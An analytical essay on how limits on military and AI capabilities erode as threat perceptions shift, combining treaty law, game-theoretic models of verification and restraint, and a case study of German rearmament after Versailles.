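# Why limits on military and AI capabilities erode when threat perceptions change

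## What capability restraints are and how they end

A capability restraint is a limit on what an actor may build, hold or develop, such as a ceiling on the number of battleships in a navy. A rule against shelling hospitals is not a capability restraint, because it limits how an actor may use weapons it already has. States have accepted capability restraints on armies, fortresses, warships and missiles for centuries. In *Enemies in Agreement*, the political scientist Jane Vaynman dates the earliest identifiable arms control agreement to 1713. Artificial intelligence is the newest field for such restraints. Leading AI companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which are policies that specify which dangerous capabilities trigger extra safeguards or a halt. Some researchers also want states to agree on a compute cap, a limit on the computation used to train an AI model.

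Many of the military limits were meant to be permanent, and a good number stopped restraining anyone without being formally repealed. Japan promised in its 1947 constitution never to maintain land, sea or air forces. It has had armed forces since 1954, and the wording has not changed. The victors of the First World War never formally repealed the arms clauses of the 1919 Treaty of Versailles, but Germany was well on the way to building a new air force before it admitted to having one. In most such cases, someone had come to see a new or larger threat, or claimed to. It is harder to explain why that should undo a limit, or to tell whether a better-drafted limit would have held.

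The phrase "capability restraint" comes from writing on AI safety. In *Paths and waystations in AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith used it to mean a civilisation's ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it. The phrase applies equally well to the limits themselves, whether on arms or AI.

### Who sets the limit

An imposed restraint is one that others force on an actor, as the Allies did in 1919 when they cut the German army to 100,000 men. A negotiated restraint is one that actors agree among themselves, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1987 when they agreed to give up their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A self-imposed restraint is one that an actor adopts alone. Maas, in *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, gives the example of radiological "death dust" weapons, which the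 United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed.

Versailles is the most famous imposed restraint, but there were several others. *From Versailles to Baghdad*, a volume from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), has chapters on the military clauses that Hungary, Romania, Bulgaria and Finland had to accept after the Second World War. Imposed and agreed restraints can also be hard to separate. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer describes the ten-to-six ratio in interwar naval strength as something the United States and Britain imposed on Japan, although Japan signed the treaty.

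The kind of limit determines whose fears can weaken it. Victors who impose a limit on a defeated enemy may loosen it when they come to fear another country more, because the old enemy's soldiers are then useful to them. A self-imposed limit depends on one actor's view of its rivals. Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, describes an AI developer "burning a lead", which means slowing down to work on safety while it is still ahead. The developer can do this only for as long as its lead lasts, and a rival that speeds up shortens that time.

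Negotiated limits are further complicated because their supporters often want different things. Maurer distinguishes those who want disarmament for its own sake, those who want to remove weapons that reward striking first, and those who want an advantage over a dangerous rival. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which restricted American and Soviet missile defences, had support from all three groups. When circumstances change, such a treaty can lose one group's support and still satisfy the others, and its purpose can shift without any change to its wording.

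### What threat perception is

Threat perception is an actor's judgement of what others could do to it and how likely they are to do it. Intentions are usually much harder to observe than capabilities. The judgement can drive policy even when it is wrong. Patell and Guest (2026) write in *Demonstrating Restraint* that it may be technically impossible for the United States to use powerful AI to shift the international balance of power dramatically. But if rival states believe it is possible, they may be more likely to take extreme preventive action.

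The judgement can change when a rival arms or attacks someone, or when an outside power, meaning an actor not bound by the restraint, can threaten those who are. It can also change when new technology makes a limit on one weapon matter less or a missing limit matter more, or when a new government reads the same facts differently.

Vaynman argues that a shift in perception can sometimes encourage restraint. She imagines an observer estimating the probability that the other side has strong incentives to cheat. The observer is confident at 90 or 10 per cent and most uncertain at 50 per cent. Political upheaval in the other country moves a confident observer's estimate towards 50 per cent. An observer that had expected cheating now finds an agreement with intrusive monitoring worth the risk, while one that had expected cooperation wants to replace an informal understanding with a written agreement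 and some light reporting. In September 1987 Ronald Reagan's advisers argued over whether the new Soviet leaders really meant to cooperate, and so over how much verification to demand. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles followed three months later.

Vaynman argues that adversaries who confidently expect each other to cheat do not sign agreements. It is reasonable to guess that such adversaries also see less reason to stay in the agreements they already have, though Vaynman's argument is about how agreements begin.

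### Seven forms of erosion

Erosion is the weakening of a restraint, whether or not anyone ends it formally. It takes seven forms.

| Form | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | An actor breaks the limit in secret or in disguise | Germany trained military pilots in the Soviet Union in the 1920s |
| Reinterpretation | The text stays the same and officials or courts change their view of what it permits | Japanese governments read the constitution as allowing forces for self-defence |
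| Displacement | Competition moves to a capability that has no limit | Naval powers that had capped battleships in 1922 competed in cruisers |
| Suspension | An actor stops performing its obligations without leaving | Russia did so in 2023 under New START, the last treaty on American and Russian long-range nuclear forces |
| Withdrawal | A party announces that it is leaving, and leaves | The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 |
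| Expiry | The agreed term runs out and nobody renews it | New START ran out in February 2026 |
| Release | Those who imposed the limit loosen it | The Western Allies let West Germany raise an army in 1955 |

Withdrawal, expiry and formal release happen on a recorded date. Evasion may come to light decades later, if at all, and displacement need not breach any agreement. Counting exits therefore misses much of the erosion of arms control, because a treaty can keep all its members and still limit very little.

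### The features that drafters can choose

The most obvious choice is whether an agreement has a fixed term. Next comes the withdrawal clause, which sets out when and how a party may leave. Helfer (2012), in *Terminating Treaties*, sorts these clauses into five types. Some let a party leave at any time, and others only after a fixed number of years, at set intervals, or on a particular occasion. Under the fifth type, a state leaves automatically when it ratifies a later treaty.

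Most withdrawal clauses do not require a state to give reasons. Arms control treaties are the main exception. They usually include a supreme-interests clause, which lets a party leave if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The departing state has to explain its decision, but it judges for itself whether the events were grave enough.

The notice period is the time between announcing withdrawal and being free of the limit. Helfer finds that twelve and six months are the most common periods; the ABM Treaty required six months, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three. Whether that is long depends on the breakout time, the time an actor needs to build the forbidden capability once it decides to. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 required two years' notice, which gave rivals real warning because a battleship took three years or more to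 build. If a state can assemble a weapon in weeks, six months' notice protects the others only if the departing state keeps to the limit until the notice period ends.

An escalator clause lets parties exceed a limit by a stated procedure if an outside power exceeds it, so that they can respond without abandoning the treaty. The clause is less useful in a treaty that already includes every state able to threaten its members. A treaty that is hard to amend can outlast a passing panic, but it can also push governments to reinterpret its terms because they cannot change them openly.

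Verification, which lets parties check that others keep to a limit, costs money and exposes secrets. In 1988 George Shultz, then the American secretary of state, told colleagues that they would have to weigh the intrusiveness of the inspections they wanted against the effect on their own security. A body for disputes lets parties raise a suspicion of cheating before it becomes a reason to leave.

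### The default law of leaving a treaty

If a treaty does not say how states can leave it, general international law applies. The main rules are in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980), which covers only treaties between states. So a company that drops a promise from its safety framework, or a government that reverses its own policy, does not break these rules.

The basic rule, in Article 54, is that a state may leave a treaty as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. If a treaty has no provision on ending or leaving, Article 56 allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. Even then, the state must give at least twelve months' notice.

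That reference to the treaty's nature was a compromise. Helfer recounts that Sir Humphrey Waldock, who drafted proposals for the United Nations' International Law Commission in 1963, wanted a list of treaties that would continue indefinitely, including peace and disarmament treaties. The drafters disagreed over his scheme and settled on vaguer wording, so it is still arguable whether a state may leave a disarmament treaty that has no exit clause. The rule does have some force in practice. When North Korea tried in 1997 to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no such clause, the UN Secretary-General refused to accept the withdrawal, and North Korea later resumed reporting under the covenant.

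Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty limiting a state's capabilities is void if it was imposed by a threat or use of force that violates the principles of the UN Charter. Article 75 allows for obligations that fall on an aggressor as a result of measures that comply with the Charter. Modern law therefore allows for disarming a defeated aggressor, but not the victim of a conquest.

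A state can invoke a growing threat mainly through Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which covers fundamental changes of circumstances. The article applies only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms the obligations they still have to perform. A state cannot rely on a change caused by its own breach of an obligation to the other parties. If it meets these conditions, it may withdraw from the treaty or suspend it.

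Courts have read this rule narrowly. The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), about a 1977 agreement between Hungary and Czechoslovakia to build locks and power stations on the Danube. Hungary abandoned its share of the work in 1989 and in 1992 gave six days' notice that it was ending the treaty, citing political upheaval since 1977, the project's falling profitability and advances in environmental knowledge and law. The court held, by eleven votes to four, that the treaty was still in force. It found that political conditions had been relevant to this joint investment in energy and navigation but were not an essential basis of the countries' consent. It added that a plea of changed circumstances should succeed only in exceptional cases. The court also found that both countries had broken the treaty, but that these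 breaches had not ended it.

The argument that changed circumstances justify ending a treaty might be stronger for an arms treaty in one respect, since the military situation is much closer to the purpose of an arms treaty than the political climate is to the purpose of a dam. It would probably be weaker on whether the change was unforeseen, because thinking about future threats is part of an arms negotiator's job.

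In July 2025 Ukraine suspended the 1997 convention against anti-personnel mines. According to Human Rights Watch's *Ukraine Suspends Vital Mine Ban Treaty* (2025), the suspension law cites Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Russia had never joined the mine convention and was using such mines in its invasion. Ukraine's foreign ministry argued that these circumstances "did not exist and could not have been foreseen" when Ukraine joined, as quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's Foreign Ministry explains withdrawal from Ottawa Convention* (2025). The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty Suspension* (2025) replies that Article 62 does not apply to armed conflict and that the mine convention's duties hold "under any circumstances".

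The international lawyer Robert Kolb is more divided in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026). He thinks an argument from changed circumstances is possible, partly because the test is whether the parties actually foresaw the change, not whether they could have. But he notes that no international tribunal has found a fundamental change of circumstances since the Vienna Convention came into force. The other members of the mine convention concluded in December 2025 that the convention does not permit suspension.

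Two details of the case matter beyond landmines. First, Article 60 lets states respond to a serious breach by another party, but Russia was not a party, so nothing it did could count as a breach. Members of other treaties likewise cannot invoke Article 60 over an outside power's arms buildup, however large. Second, the mine convention delays withdrawal by a state at war until the war is over. Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which feared a Russian attack, could leave on six months' notice, but Ukraine was already under attack and could not leave until the war ended.

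Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests that Article 62 might one day apply to an AI treaty if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced systems than its members. But Article 62 covers only changes the parties did not foresee, and negotiators who have read Finke will have foreseen this one. His own proposal includes a withdrawal clause for it. In practice, a new threat gives a state a safe legal way out only if the treaty already provides one. A government without that option has good reason to consider less open ways of eroding the limits.

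### Why the evidence is hard to read

Comparing how long restraints lasted with and without a feature such as verification does not isolate that feature's effect, because design and threat usually vary together. If Vaynman is right, states accept intrusive monitoring when they seriously fear cheating and settle for light reporting when they do not. The heavily verified treaties would then be the ones under most strain from the start.

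Simply comparing collapse rates can make verification look harmful even when it helps, if most verified treaties are between hostile states. In an invented example, verification cuts the chance of collapse within ten years from 60 to 40 per cent between hostile states, and from 15 to 10 per cent between friendlier ones. Hostile pairs make up 80 per cent of the verified treaties and 20 per cent of the unverified ones. As a result, 34 per cent of verified treaties collapse (0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 10), compared with 24 per cent of unverified ones (0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 15).

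The sample also has gaps. States may sign no treaty when fear is greatest, and when fear is slight they may sign one that only records what they would have done anyway, which is how sceptics explain much of arms control. Maas adds that people remember dramatic failures and overlook weapons that were never built, even though states abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. That is a reason to doubt that restraint always fails, although some of those programmes may have stopped because they cost too much or looked unworkable.

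No single kind of evidence overcomes all these problems. A formal model can hold the threat constant and vary the restraint's design, but only by assuming how governments behave. Archives can show who feared what, and when, but only in a small number of cases that weren't randomly selected. Large treaty datasets cover many more cases but include little information about what governments feared. Survey experiments can randomly assign a threat, but their respondents will never have to decide whether to build the weapon.

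## What theory says about restraint under a growing threat

### The security dilemma and the commitment problem

A state can abandon a limit on its weapons even when neither it nor its rival wants a war. The usual explanation is the security dilemma, which Jervis (1978) defined in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* as the problem that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make others less safe. For example, Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy that large could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

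Jervis quotes a British army memorandum of 1903 about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author reasoned that if Britain and Russia both built one, they would waste a good deal of money and be no better off, but if only Russia built one, Britain would be much worse off. He therefore favoured building, and never mentioned the possibility that neither country would build one.

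Even if both sides prefer restraint, they face a commitment problem. Each would gain if the other could rely on its promise, but neither can guarantee that it will still want to keep that promise later. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind themselves or their successors. A state may therefore believe everything its rival says today and still worry about the next government.

A state deciding whether to stay restrained considers how much it would lose if its rival armed while it held back, and how likely the rival is to arm. These judgements match the two parts of threat perception. Jervis thought the fear of loss drove the security dilemma most strongly. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions because it was an island. Austria had strong neighbours and would already be in grave danger by the time an aggressor's intentions were clear, so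 it reacted to much smaller disturbances.

### A worked example

An invented game shows how the two judgements combine. Two states have agreed to a limit, and every year each state decides whether to keep to it. The table gives one state's payoffs for the year.

| | Rival stays restrained | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State stays restrained | 3 | −L |
| State arms | 4 | 1 |

L is the loss a state suffers if it keeps to the limit while its rival arms. Each state values a payoff next year at 0.8 times the same payoff this year. If either state arms, both arm in every later year. The state believes with probability q that its rival is already cheating. An honest rival will keep to the limit for as long as the state does.

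A payoff of 3 every year is worth 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 today. Mutual arming from next year onwards is worth 0.8/(1 − 0.8) = 4. The state's two options are therefore worth:

- Staying restrained: 15(1 − q) + (4 − L)q
- Arming: (4 + 4)(1 − q) + (1 + 4)q

Restraint is at least as good when 7(1 − q) ≥ (1 + L)q, which simplifies to q ≤ 7/(8 + L).

If L is 6, the state stays restrained as long as it puts the chance of its rival cheating at 50 per cent or less. If L is 20, it stays restrained only if it puts that chance at 25 per cent or less. So a state that puts the chance at 40 per cent keeps to the limit when L is 6 and abandons it when L is 20, although its rival has done nothing new. L could rise because a new weapon makes surprise attacks more damaging or because the state loses an ally.

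| Situation | Highest tolerable chance of cheating |
|---|---|
| L is 6 | 50% |
| L rises to 20 | 25% |
| Faster detection then cuts L from 20 to 10 | 39% |
| L is 6, but next year counts for only half as much as this year | 12.5% |
| L is 6, but mutual restraint is worth 2 a year instead of 3 | 22% |

Faster detection helps because a state that learns of cheating early can start arming sooner and spends less time exposed. The fourth row could describe a government that expects the rivalry to be settled soon and cares less about what follows. The last row represents an outside power in a simple way. When an armed third state threatens two restrained states, they gain less from their agreement, so it takes less suspicion of each other for them to abandon it.

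The effects can also reinforce each other. If L rises for both states, each has reason to think the other is closer to arming, so each state's estimate of q rises while its tolerance falls.

At the other extreme, if being caught restrained is no worse than mutual arming (a payoff of 1), the state can stay restrained whatever it believes. Jervis similarly argues that a state that could survive a surprise attack can wait to see what the other side does. He adds that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee a rival's future intentions, although it provides warning. Dividing a large bargain into small steps also helps, since neither side can lose much at any one step.

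### Why states do not simply inspect each other

If detection helps this much, states should be eager to agree on inspections. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain why they often refuse. In their model, one state could arm and the other tries to find out whether it is doing so. A secret weapons programme costs k and succeeds with probability λ in each period. If it has not yet succeeded, the other state detects it with probability τ. When monitoring carries no risk of its own, a deal is possible if

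δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here δ is the weight on the next period, S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and G is what the first state would gain from the finished weapon compared with being caught and punished. The left side is the most the state can lose if it is caught cheating, and the right side is its expected profit from cheating. A programme that succeeds faster or matters more therefore requires closer monitoring.

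Inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also see how well a base is defended and what else a factory makes. Monitoring therefore has to be close enough to catch cheating, but it must not reveal so much that the watching state would rather attack or arm than keep the deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security. It is also a commitment problem, because the watching state cannot credibly promise to ignore what it learns. Sometimes no level of monitoring meets both requirements. If inspectors could see only the forbidden weapons, some level of monitoring would always make a deal possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

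The model holds the threat constant, but comparing cases within it suggests that a growing threat can leave less room for a deal in two ways. The watching state needs to see more if the weapon becomes quicker to build, and the other state can't safely show as much if the watching state gets better at exploiting what it sees.

Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War is Coe and Vaynman's starkest case. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. The United States had missed much of Iraq's earlier nuclear work and doubted it could detect new work without inspectors. But it was also trying to help Saddam Hussein's opponents overthrow him. The CIA had penetrated inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. The inspectors wanted access to Saddam's palaces and to the security office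 that concealed the weapons programmes and protected him. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took Iraq's obstruction as evidence that it was hiding weapons.

Coe and Vaynman conclude that full inspections would have prevented the 2003 invasion. This conclusion depends on their view that Washington wanted Saddam gone largely because of the weapons. If Washington would have wanted him gone anyway, proof of disarmament might have changed less. Either way, there is strong evidence that Saddam feared the inspections themselves.

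The trade-off also helps explain which weapons the great powers limited between the world wars. Spies and newspapers could keep track of battleships, so the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Limits on armies and air forces needed them because civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers and conscripts could quickly enlarge an army. France insisted on inspections. Britain refused, partly because it feared they would reveal that its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and that France would then stop believing British promises of help against Germany. The powers reached no agreement on land or air forces. The naval treaties did not last, even though battleships remained easy to count. Coe and Vaynman attribute the treaties' end to political changes in Germany and Japan, which the model does not include.

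During the Cold War, better technology and narrower inspections made some deals possible. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks led to the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks agreements (SALT I) in 1972, after satellites had made missile silos easy to count. Satellites could not reliably track the smaller mobile missiles covered by the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range forces. American negotiators first proposed inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors to have the same access to American factories. They later devised a sensor for a single production site that showed whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Soviet leaders decided that their generals opposed inspections more to hide incompetence than to protect military strength.

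Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of world military spending over the past two centuries. It is unknown how much of that spending safer inspections would have avoided.

### Civilian technology and the difficulty of checking

Some technologies make the trade-off much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies on two dimensions. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Inspectors need to see more if military and civilian uses look alike, and they will learn more about things they were not sent to inspect if the technology is widely used.

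| | Narrow use | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to checking | Warships: intrusive inspections are risky, but less necessary |
| Hard to distinguish | Nuclear technology: intrusive inspections are necessary, and usually tolerable | Drones, cyber weapons, space weapons: both problems are severe |

States failed to reach arms control agreements on almost every technology in the bottom right corner, which Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone". Some of those technologies are fairly new, so states have had less time to negotiate about them, and a country with a large lead may not want any limit. The article tries to separate the effect of technology from such political causes, which is hard with 24 cases.

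A technology's position in the table can also change. If civilian industry adopts a formerly specialised military technology, or learns to convert its products to military use more quickly, an old inspection system provides less assurance. Verifying limits on AI raises the same problem, because civilian and military users can run AI on similar chips.

### When doubt makes agreement easier

Vaynman's account describes how doubt can help restraint, whereas in the theories discussed so far more suspicion always hurts it. In this account, trusting states "hedge" with a lightly monitored agreement, while suspicious ones take a risk on a heavily monitored one.

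The worked game gives a similar pattern. Rearranging the condition for restraint gives L ≤ 7/q − 8, where L is the loss from being caught restrained and q is the state's estimate of the chance that the other side will cheat. If L is 20 without monitoring, a trusting state whose estimate rises from 10 to 30 per cent needs to reduce L to about 15, and regular reporting might be enough. A suspicious state whose estimate falls from 90 to 60 per cent needs to get L below 4, which probably takes inspectors. At 90 per cent, any such loss is too large for an agreement to be worth signing.

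Like Reagan's advisers, Mikhail Gorbachev's were in doubt before the 1987 treaty. Vaynman notes that in late 1986 they were trying to work out what the Iran–Contra scandal and the Republicans' midterm losses meant for American policy. A growing threat may remove such uncertainty. If a rival's build-up leaves little doubt that it is hostile, q moves from the uncertain middle towards 90 per cent, and the reason to take a chance on an agreement disappears.

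### Temporary escape at a price

Some agreements let a party suspend its obligations for a time without leaving. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner, 2001) models such escape clauses for tariffs. In the model, governments sometimes face a sudden, temporary rise in domestic pressure to protect an industry. An agreement without an escape clause breaks down when that pressure becomes too great. With one, a government can raise its tariffs for a while, accept a penalty and then resume its obligations.

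The penalty has to be moderate, which the payoffs from the worked game can illustrate. Take a state that fully trusts its rival. Arming alone normally gains it 1 in the first year (4 instead of 3), while the collapse of restraint costs it 2 in every later year, worth 8 today. It therefore keeps to the limit. Now let some emergency raise the one-year gain to 10, and assume that such emergencies are rare:

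- With no escape clause, the state breaks the agreement and comes out 2 ahead.
- With a penalty of 5, it uses the clause, comes out 5 ahead and returns to the limit.
- With a penalty of 9, using the clause would leave it only 1 ahead, so it breaks the agreement anyway.
- With a penalty of 0.5, it would use the clause even in ordinary years, and the limit would mean little.

Trade practice fits the prediction that governments use an exception more often when doing so has milder consequences for them. Rosendorff and Milner report that countries invoked the main escape clause of the postwar trade agreement, the GATT, 150 times between 1950 and 1994. Invoking it entitled trading partners to receive compensation or to retaliate. Using the rules against "dumping", or selling abroad at unfairly low prices, had milder consequences, and countries did so more than two thousand times from 1970.

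The ABM Treaty, the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and most of the SALT agreements had no clause for temporary escape. Rosendorff and Milner suggest that this is because leaders face fewer sudden domestic pressures over arms than over trade. Another plausible reason is that a government can remove a tariff next year, but missiles built during an emergency remain after it ends, and the other side has been exposed in the meantime. An escalator clause reduces that exposure by letting all the parties exceed the limit together, though it does not remove the extra weapons afterwards.

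### Does arms control fail when it is most needed?

The strategist Colin Gray thought that much of this theory started from the wrong premise. In *House of Cards*, he described an "Arms Control Paradox" in which the more inclined countries are to fight each other, the less interested they are in limiting their weapons. Friendly countries can easily agree on limits but hardly need them.

In a 1982 essay reprinted in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (2026), Gray also attacked the idea that the superpowers simply reacted to each other's weapons. He argued that Soviet arms programmes followed five-year plans and responded more to the overall level of American defence spending than to particular weapons. He thought that only the United States wanted to spend less on defence and cap the arms race, though American negotiators had assumed that both sides did. If he was right, a game with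 identical players is an inaccurate model of the rivalry.

Two writers at the National Institute for Public Policy, the American think tank that Gray co-founded, have recently restated his case. In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025) observes that the United States neither wants nor needs arms control treaties with Britain or France. In his view, Russia and China are building up their forces to replace the existing world order and will not accept serious limits on those forces. In *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, Dodge (2026) lists five fallacies of arms control, including the belief that adversaries share American assumptions. She argues that the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons and almost stopped modernising them after the Cold War, and that no adversary did the same.

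Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, reply that states have signed agreements in tense periods as well as calm ones. Their main example from a tense period is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. They argue that governments need not trust each other as long as each believes the other sees some benefit in the deal. Gray's supporters can answer that hostility was already easing by 1987, but the same answer could be used to explain away any agreement. Testing Gray's claim would require a measure of hostility that does not depend on whether the two sides have just signed a treaty.

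Egel and Vaynman also argue that agreements can survive cheating. The ABM Treaty outlasted the Soviet Union's illegal radar at Krasnoyarsk, and the superpowers negotiated new treaties while that dispute was still open. Despite concerns about Russian violations from at least 2010, the United States kept learning about Russian forces from observation flights under the Open Skies Treaty, and it used that information during the 2014 crisis in Ukraine. Governments are evidently more patient than the players in the worked game, who never return to restraint after a violation. The 1979 SALT II agreement is a weaker example, because the United States never ratified it and Reagan cited Soviet violations when he abandoned its limits in 1986.

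Scholars still disagree about whether monitoring can make up for a rival's ambitions. Coe and Vaynman argue that with enough monitoring, a state's desire to overturn the existing order does not matter, because its rival will catch it if it cheats. But in their model the threatened state also has to offer a more generous settlement in return for restraint. A rival that expects to gain a great deal by arming will demand a great deal for not arming. Trachtenberg's pessimism is easier to defend if those demands include territory or allies that the United States would refuse to give up. It is less convincing for a narrow limit that saves both sides money and does not try to settle their larger dispute.

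Jervis argues in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War* that any theory of arms control aimed at preventing war must rest on a theory of what causes war. Inspections and warning time can reduce fear if fear is the main cause, but if one side wants what the other has, these measures can show that it is arming without making it want less.

### What the models leave open

The models predict the direction of a change's effect more reliably than its size. In the worked game, if arming alone is worth 6 instead of 4, the highest tolerable chance of cheating at L = 6 falls from 50 to 42 per cent. A larger feared loss still makes restraint more fragile, but the threshold depends on payoffs nobody can measure.

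A model also cannot show how often treaties end because of a more dangerous rival, an outside power or a change of government, and each of these causes calls for a different remedy.

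## Germany: the limits of 1919 and those after 1945

The victors of both world wars limited what Germany could build. Germany openly abandoned the limits of 1919 after sixteen years and invaded Poland four years later. After 1945 the victors banned German forces altogether, but within a decade they changed their minds and helped West Germany raise an army. They kept other limits on that army, some of which still apply.

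### The Versailles limits

The Allies did not have disarming Germany as an aim during the First World War. Fred Tanner, writing in UNIDIR's volume on defeated states, traces the decision to disarm it largely to British electoral politics. David Lloyd George, the prime minister, had campaigned on abolishing Britain's conscript army, and he could bring the troops home sooner if Germany had no large army to guard against. France thought disarmament alone would not keep it safe and also wanted to occupy German territory.

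Britain and France then argued over how Germany should recruit its soldiers, because each feared a precedent for its own army. Britain got the volunteer system it wanted, and in return France got a much lower limit on the German army's size. The proposed limit fell from 400,000 men to 200,000, then 140,000 and finally 100,000. Ordinary soldiers had to enlist for twelve years, so that Germany could not pass large numbers of men through the army and build up a trained reserve.

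The Treaty of Versailles abolished the general staff and banned tanks, poison gas, submarines and military aircraft. The navy could keep six battleships, six light cruisers, twelve destroyers and twelve torpedo boats, and no new armoured ship could exceed 10,000 tons. Germany also had to demilitarise the Rhineland, on its western border. Marshal Ferdinand Foch, the Allied commander, had wanted to control military spending too, but the Allies left this out of the treaty, and Germany later invested heavily in military research.

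The limits had no end date, because the French prime minister refused to sign a treaty under which they would lapse. However, the preamble to the military clauses presented German disarmament as a step towards limiting the arms of all nations. Germany had no part in drafting the terms. When its delegation saw the text, it asked that other countries reduce their forces and abolish conscription within two years, but the Allies declined to negotiate.

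### Inspection and evasion

An Inter-Allied Military Control Commission supervised the disarmament. Its officers could go anywhere in Germany as often as they liked, at German expense, and they carried out more than 33,000 inspections. By the spring of 1922 Germany had destroyed almost 5.9 million rifles and carbines, 104,000 machine guns and more than 13,000 aircraft.

In 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's industrial heartland, which helped get Germany to meet most of its outstanding obligations. When France and Belgium did occupy the Ruhr in 1923, in a dispute over reparations, Germany responded with passive resistance and inspections stopped for almost two years. The Allies then carried out a five-month general inspection, which found that Germany had complied with 95 per cent of the terms.

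By then the commission had become less forceful. It had originally decided by majority vote, and France had gained control because the United States stayed out. In 1923 the Allies switched to unanimous decisions, which gave British officers a veto, and UNIDIR reports that the commission's work slowed considerably.

The Allies also had less reason to worry. Germany accepted its western borders in the Locarno treaties of 1925 and joined the League of Nations in 1926. A newspaper editorial of December 1926, in the New Zealand archive Papers Past, argued that it was impracticable to accept a nation as a friend while keeping it under hostile foreign control. The Allies reached an agreement with Germany that month, and the commission left on 31 January 1927. The League could still send military experts, but they had no right to inspect sites, and the last of them left by 1930.

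Foch announced that Germany had fully complied. Time's *Momentous Transition*, a 1927 American news report, said this was untrue and that Foch knew it. It argued that the Allies had accepted a practical minimum of German armament that left France safe from attack. That judgement was defensible at the time, but the Allies withdrew their inspectors because of it and did not get them back when the danger returned.

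The German army, the Reichswehr, had broken the limits from the outset. According to German History in Documents and Images' *The Versailles Treaty* (1919), it hid weapons and gave arms, money and training to an illegal paramilitary force, the "black Reichswehr". It did its most ambitious secret work in the Soviet Union, which was also at odds with the victors. From 1925 to 1933 the Reichswehr trained pilots and tested aircraft at Lipetsk, south-east of Moscow. It also ran a tank school near Kazan and tested poison gas at a site near the Volga. The treaty forbade Germans to go abroad for military training, so training pilots at Lipetsk was itself a breach.

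Lipetsk trained only a few hundred airmen, far too few to fight a war, but it gave Germany instructors and tested designs, which shortened its breakout time. The scheme became public in December 1926, when the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the cooperation and Philipp Scheidemann, a former head of government, denounced it in the German parliament. The inspectors still left about six weeks later. Better detection would have made little difference if governments were unwilling to act on what they already knew.

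### Why nobody stopped Germany in 1935

In March 1935 Adolf Hitler's government announced that Germany had an air force. A week later it reintroduced conscription for an army of 36 divisions, although the treaty allowed only ten. Britain protested, and in the same note asked whether its foreign secretary could still visit Berlin as planned. Britain, France and Italy condemned the move at a meeting in Stresa, as did the League's Council, but they imposed no penalty.

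In June 1935 Britain signed the Anglo-German Naval Agreement, which let Germany build a fleet of up to 35 per cent of British tonnage. Within that total, Germany could have submarines up to 45 per cent of British submarine tonnage, and could claim equality in special circumstances. The Treaty of Versailles had banned German submarines. Britain signed without the agreement of France or Italy, its partners at Stresa. The British navy had to prepare for a possible war with Japan as well, and British leaders preferred a capped German fleet to an unlimited one. Hitler renounced the agreement in April 1939.

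The Allies failed to act partly because stopping Germany would have meant occupying territory and perhaps fighting. The Ruhr occupation had been expensive and had isolated France, and both Britain and France were still suffering from the Depression. In the 1920s the Allies could have enforced the limits at little military risk but saw little need to. By 1935 the need was much clearer, but intervention had become much more dangerous as Germany rearmed.

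Doubts about the treaty's fairness made enforcement harder to justify. A world disarmament conference opened in Geneva in 1932, and that December Britain, France, Italy and the United States accepted the principle of equal rights for Germany. The conference produced no agreement, and Hitler blamed the other powers' failure to disarm when he announced conscription in March 1935. Britain and France had offered that February to replace the Versailles arms clauses as part of a wider settlement, so going to war to enforce them would have been awkward.

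Fear of the Soviet Union probably mattered more in 1919 than in 1935. When the Allies drafted the treaty, British and American officials worried that a very small German army could not contain a communist revolution. By 1935 the Soviet Union also divided the Allies. France signed a mutual assistance treaty with it in May, while many British Conservatives did not want to depend on Moscow.

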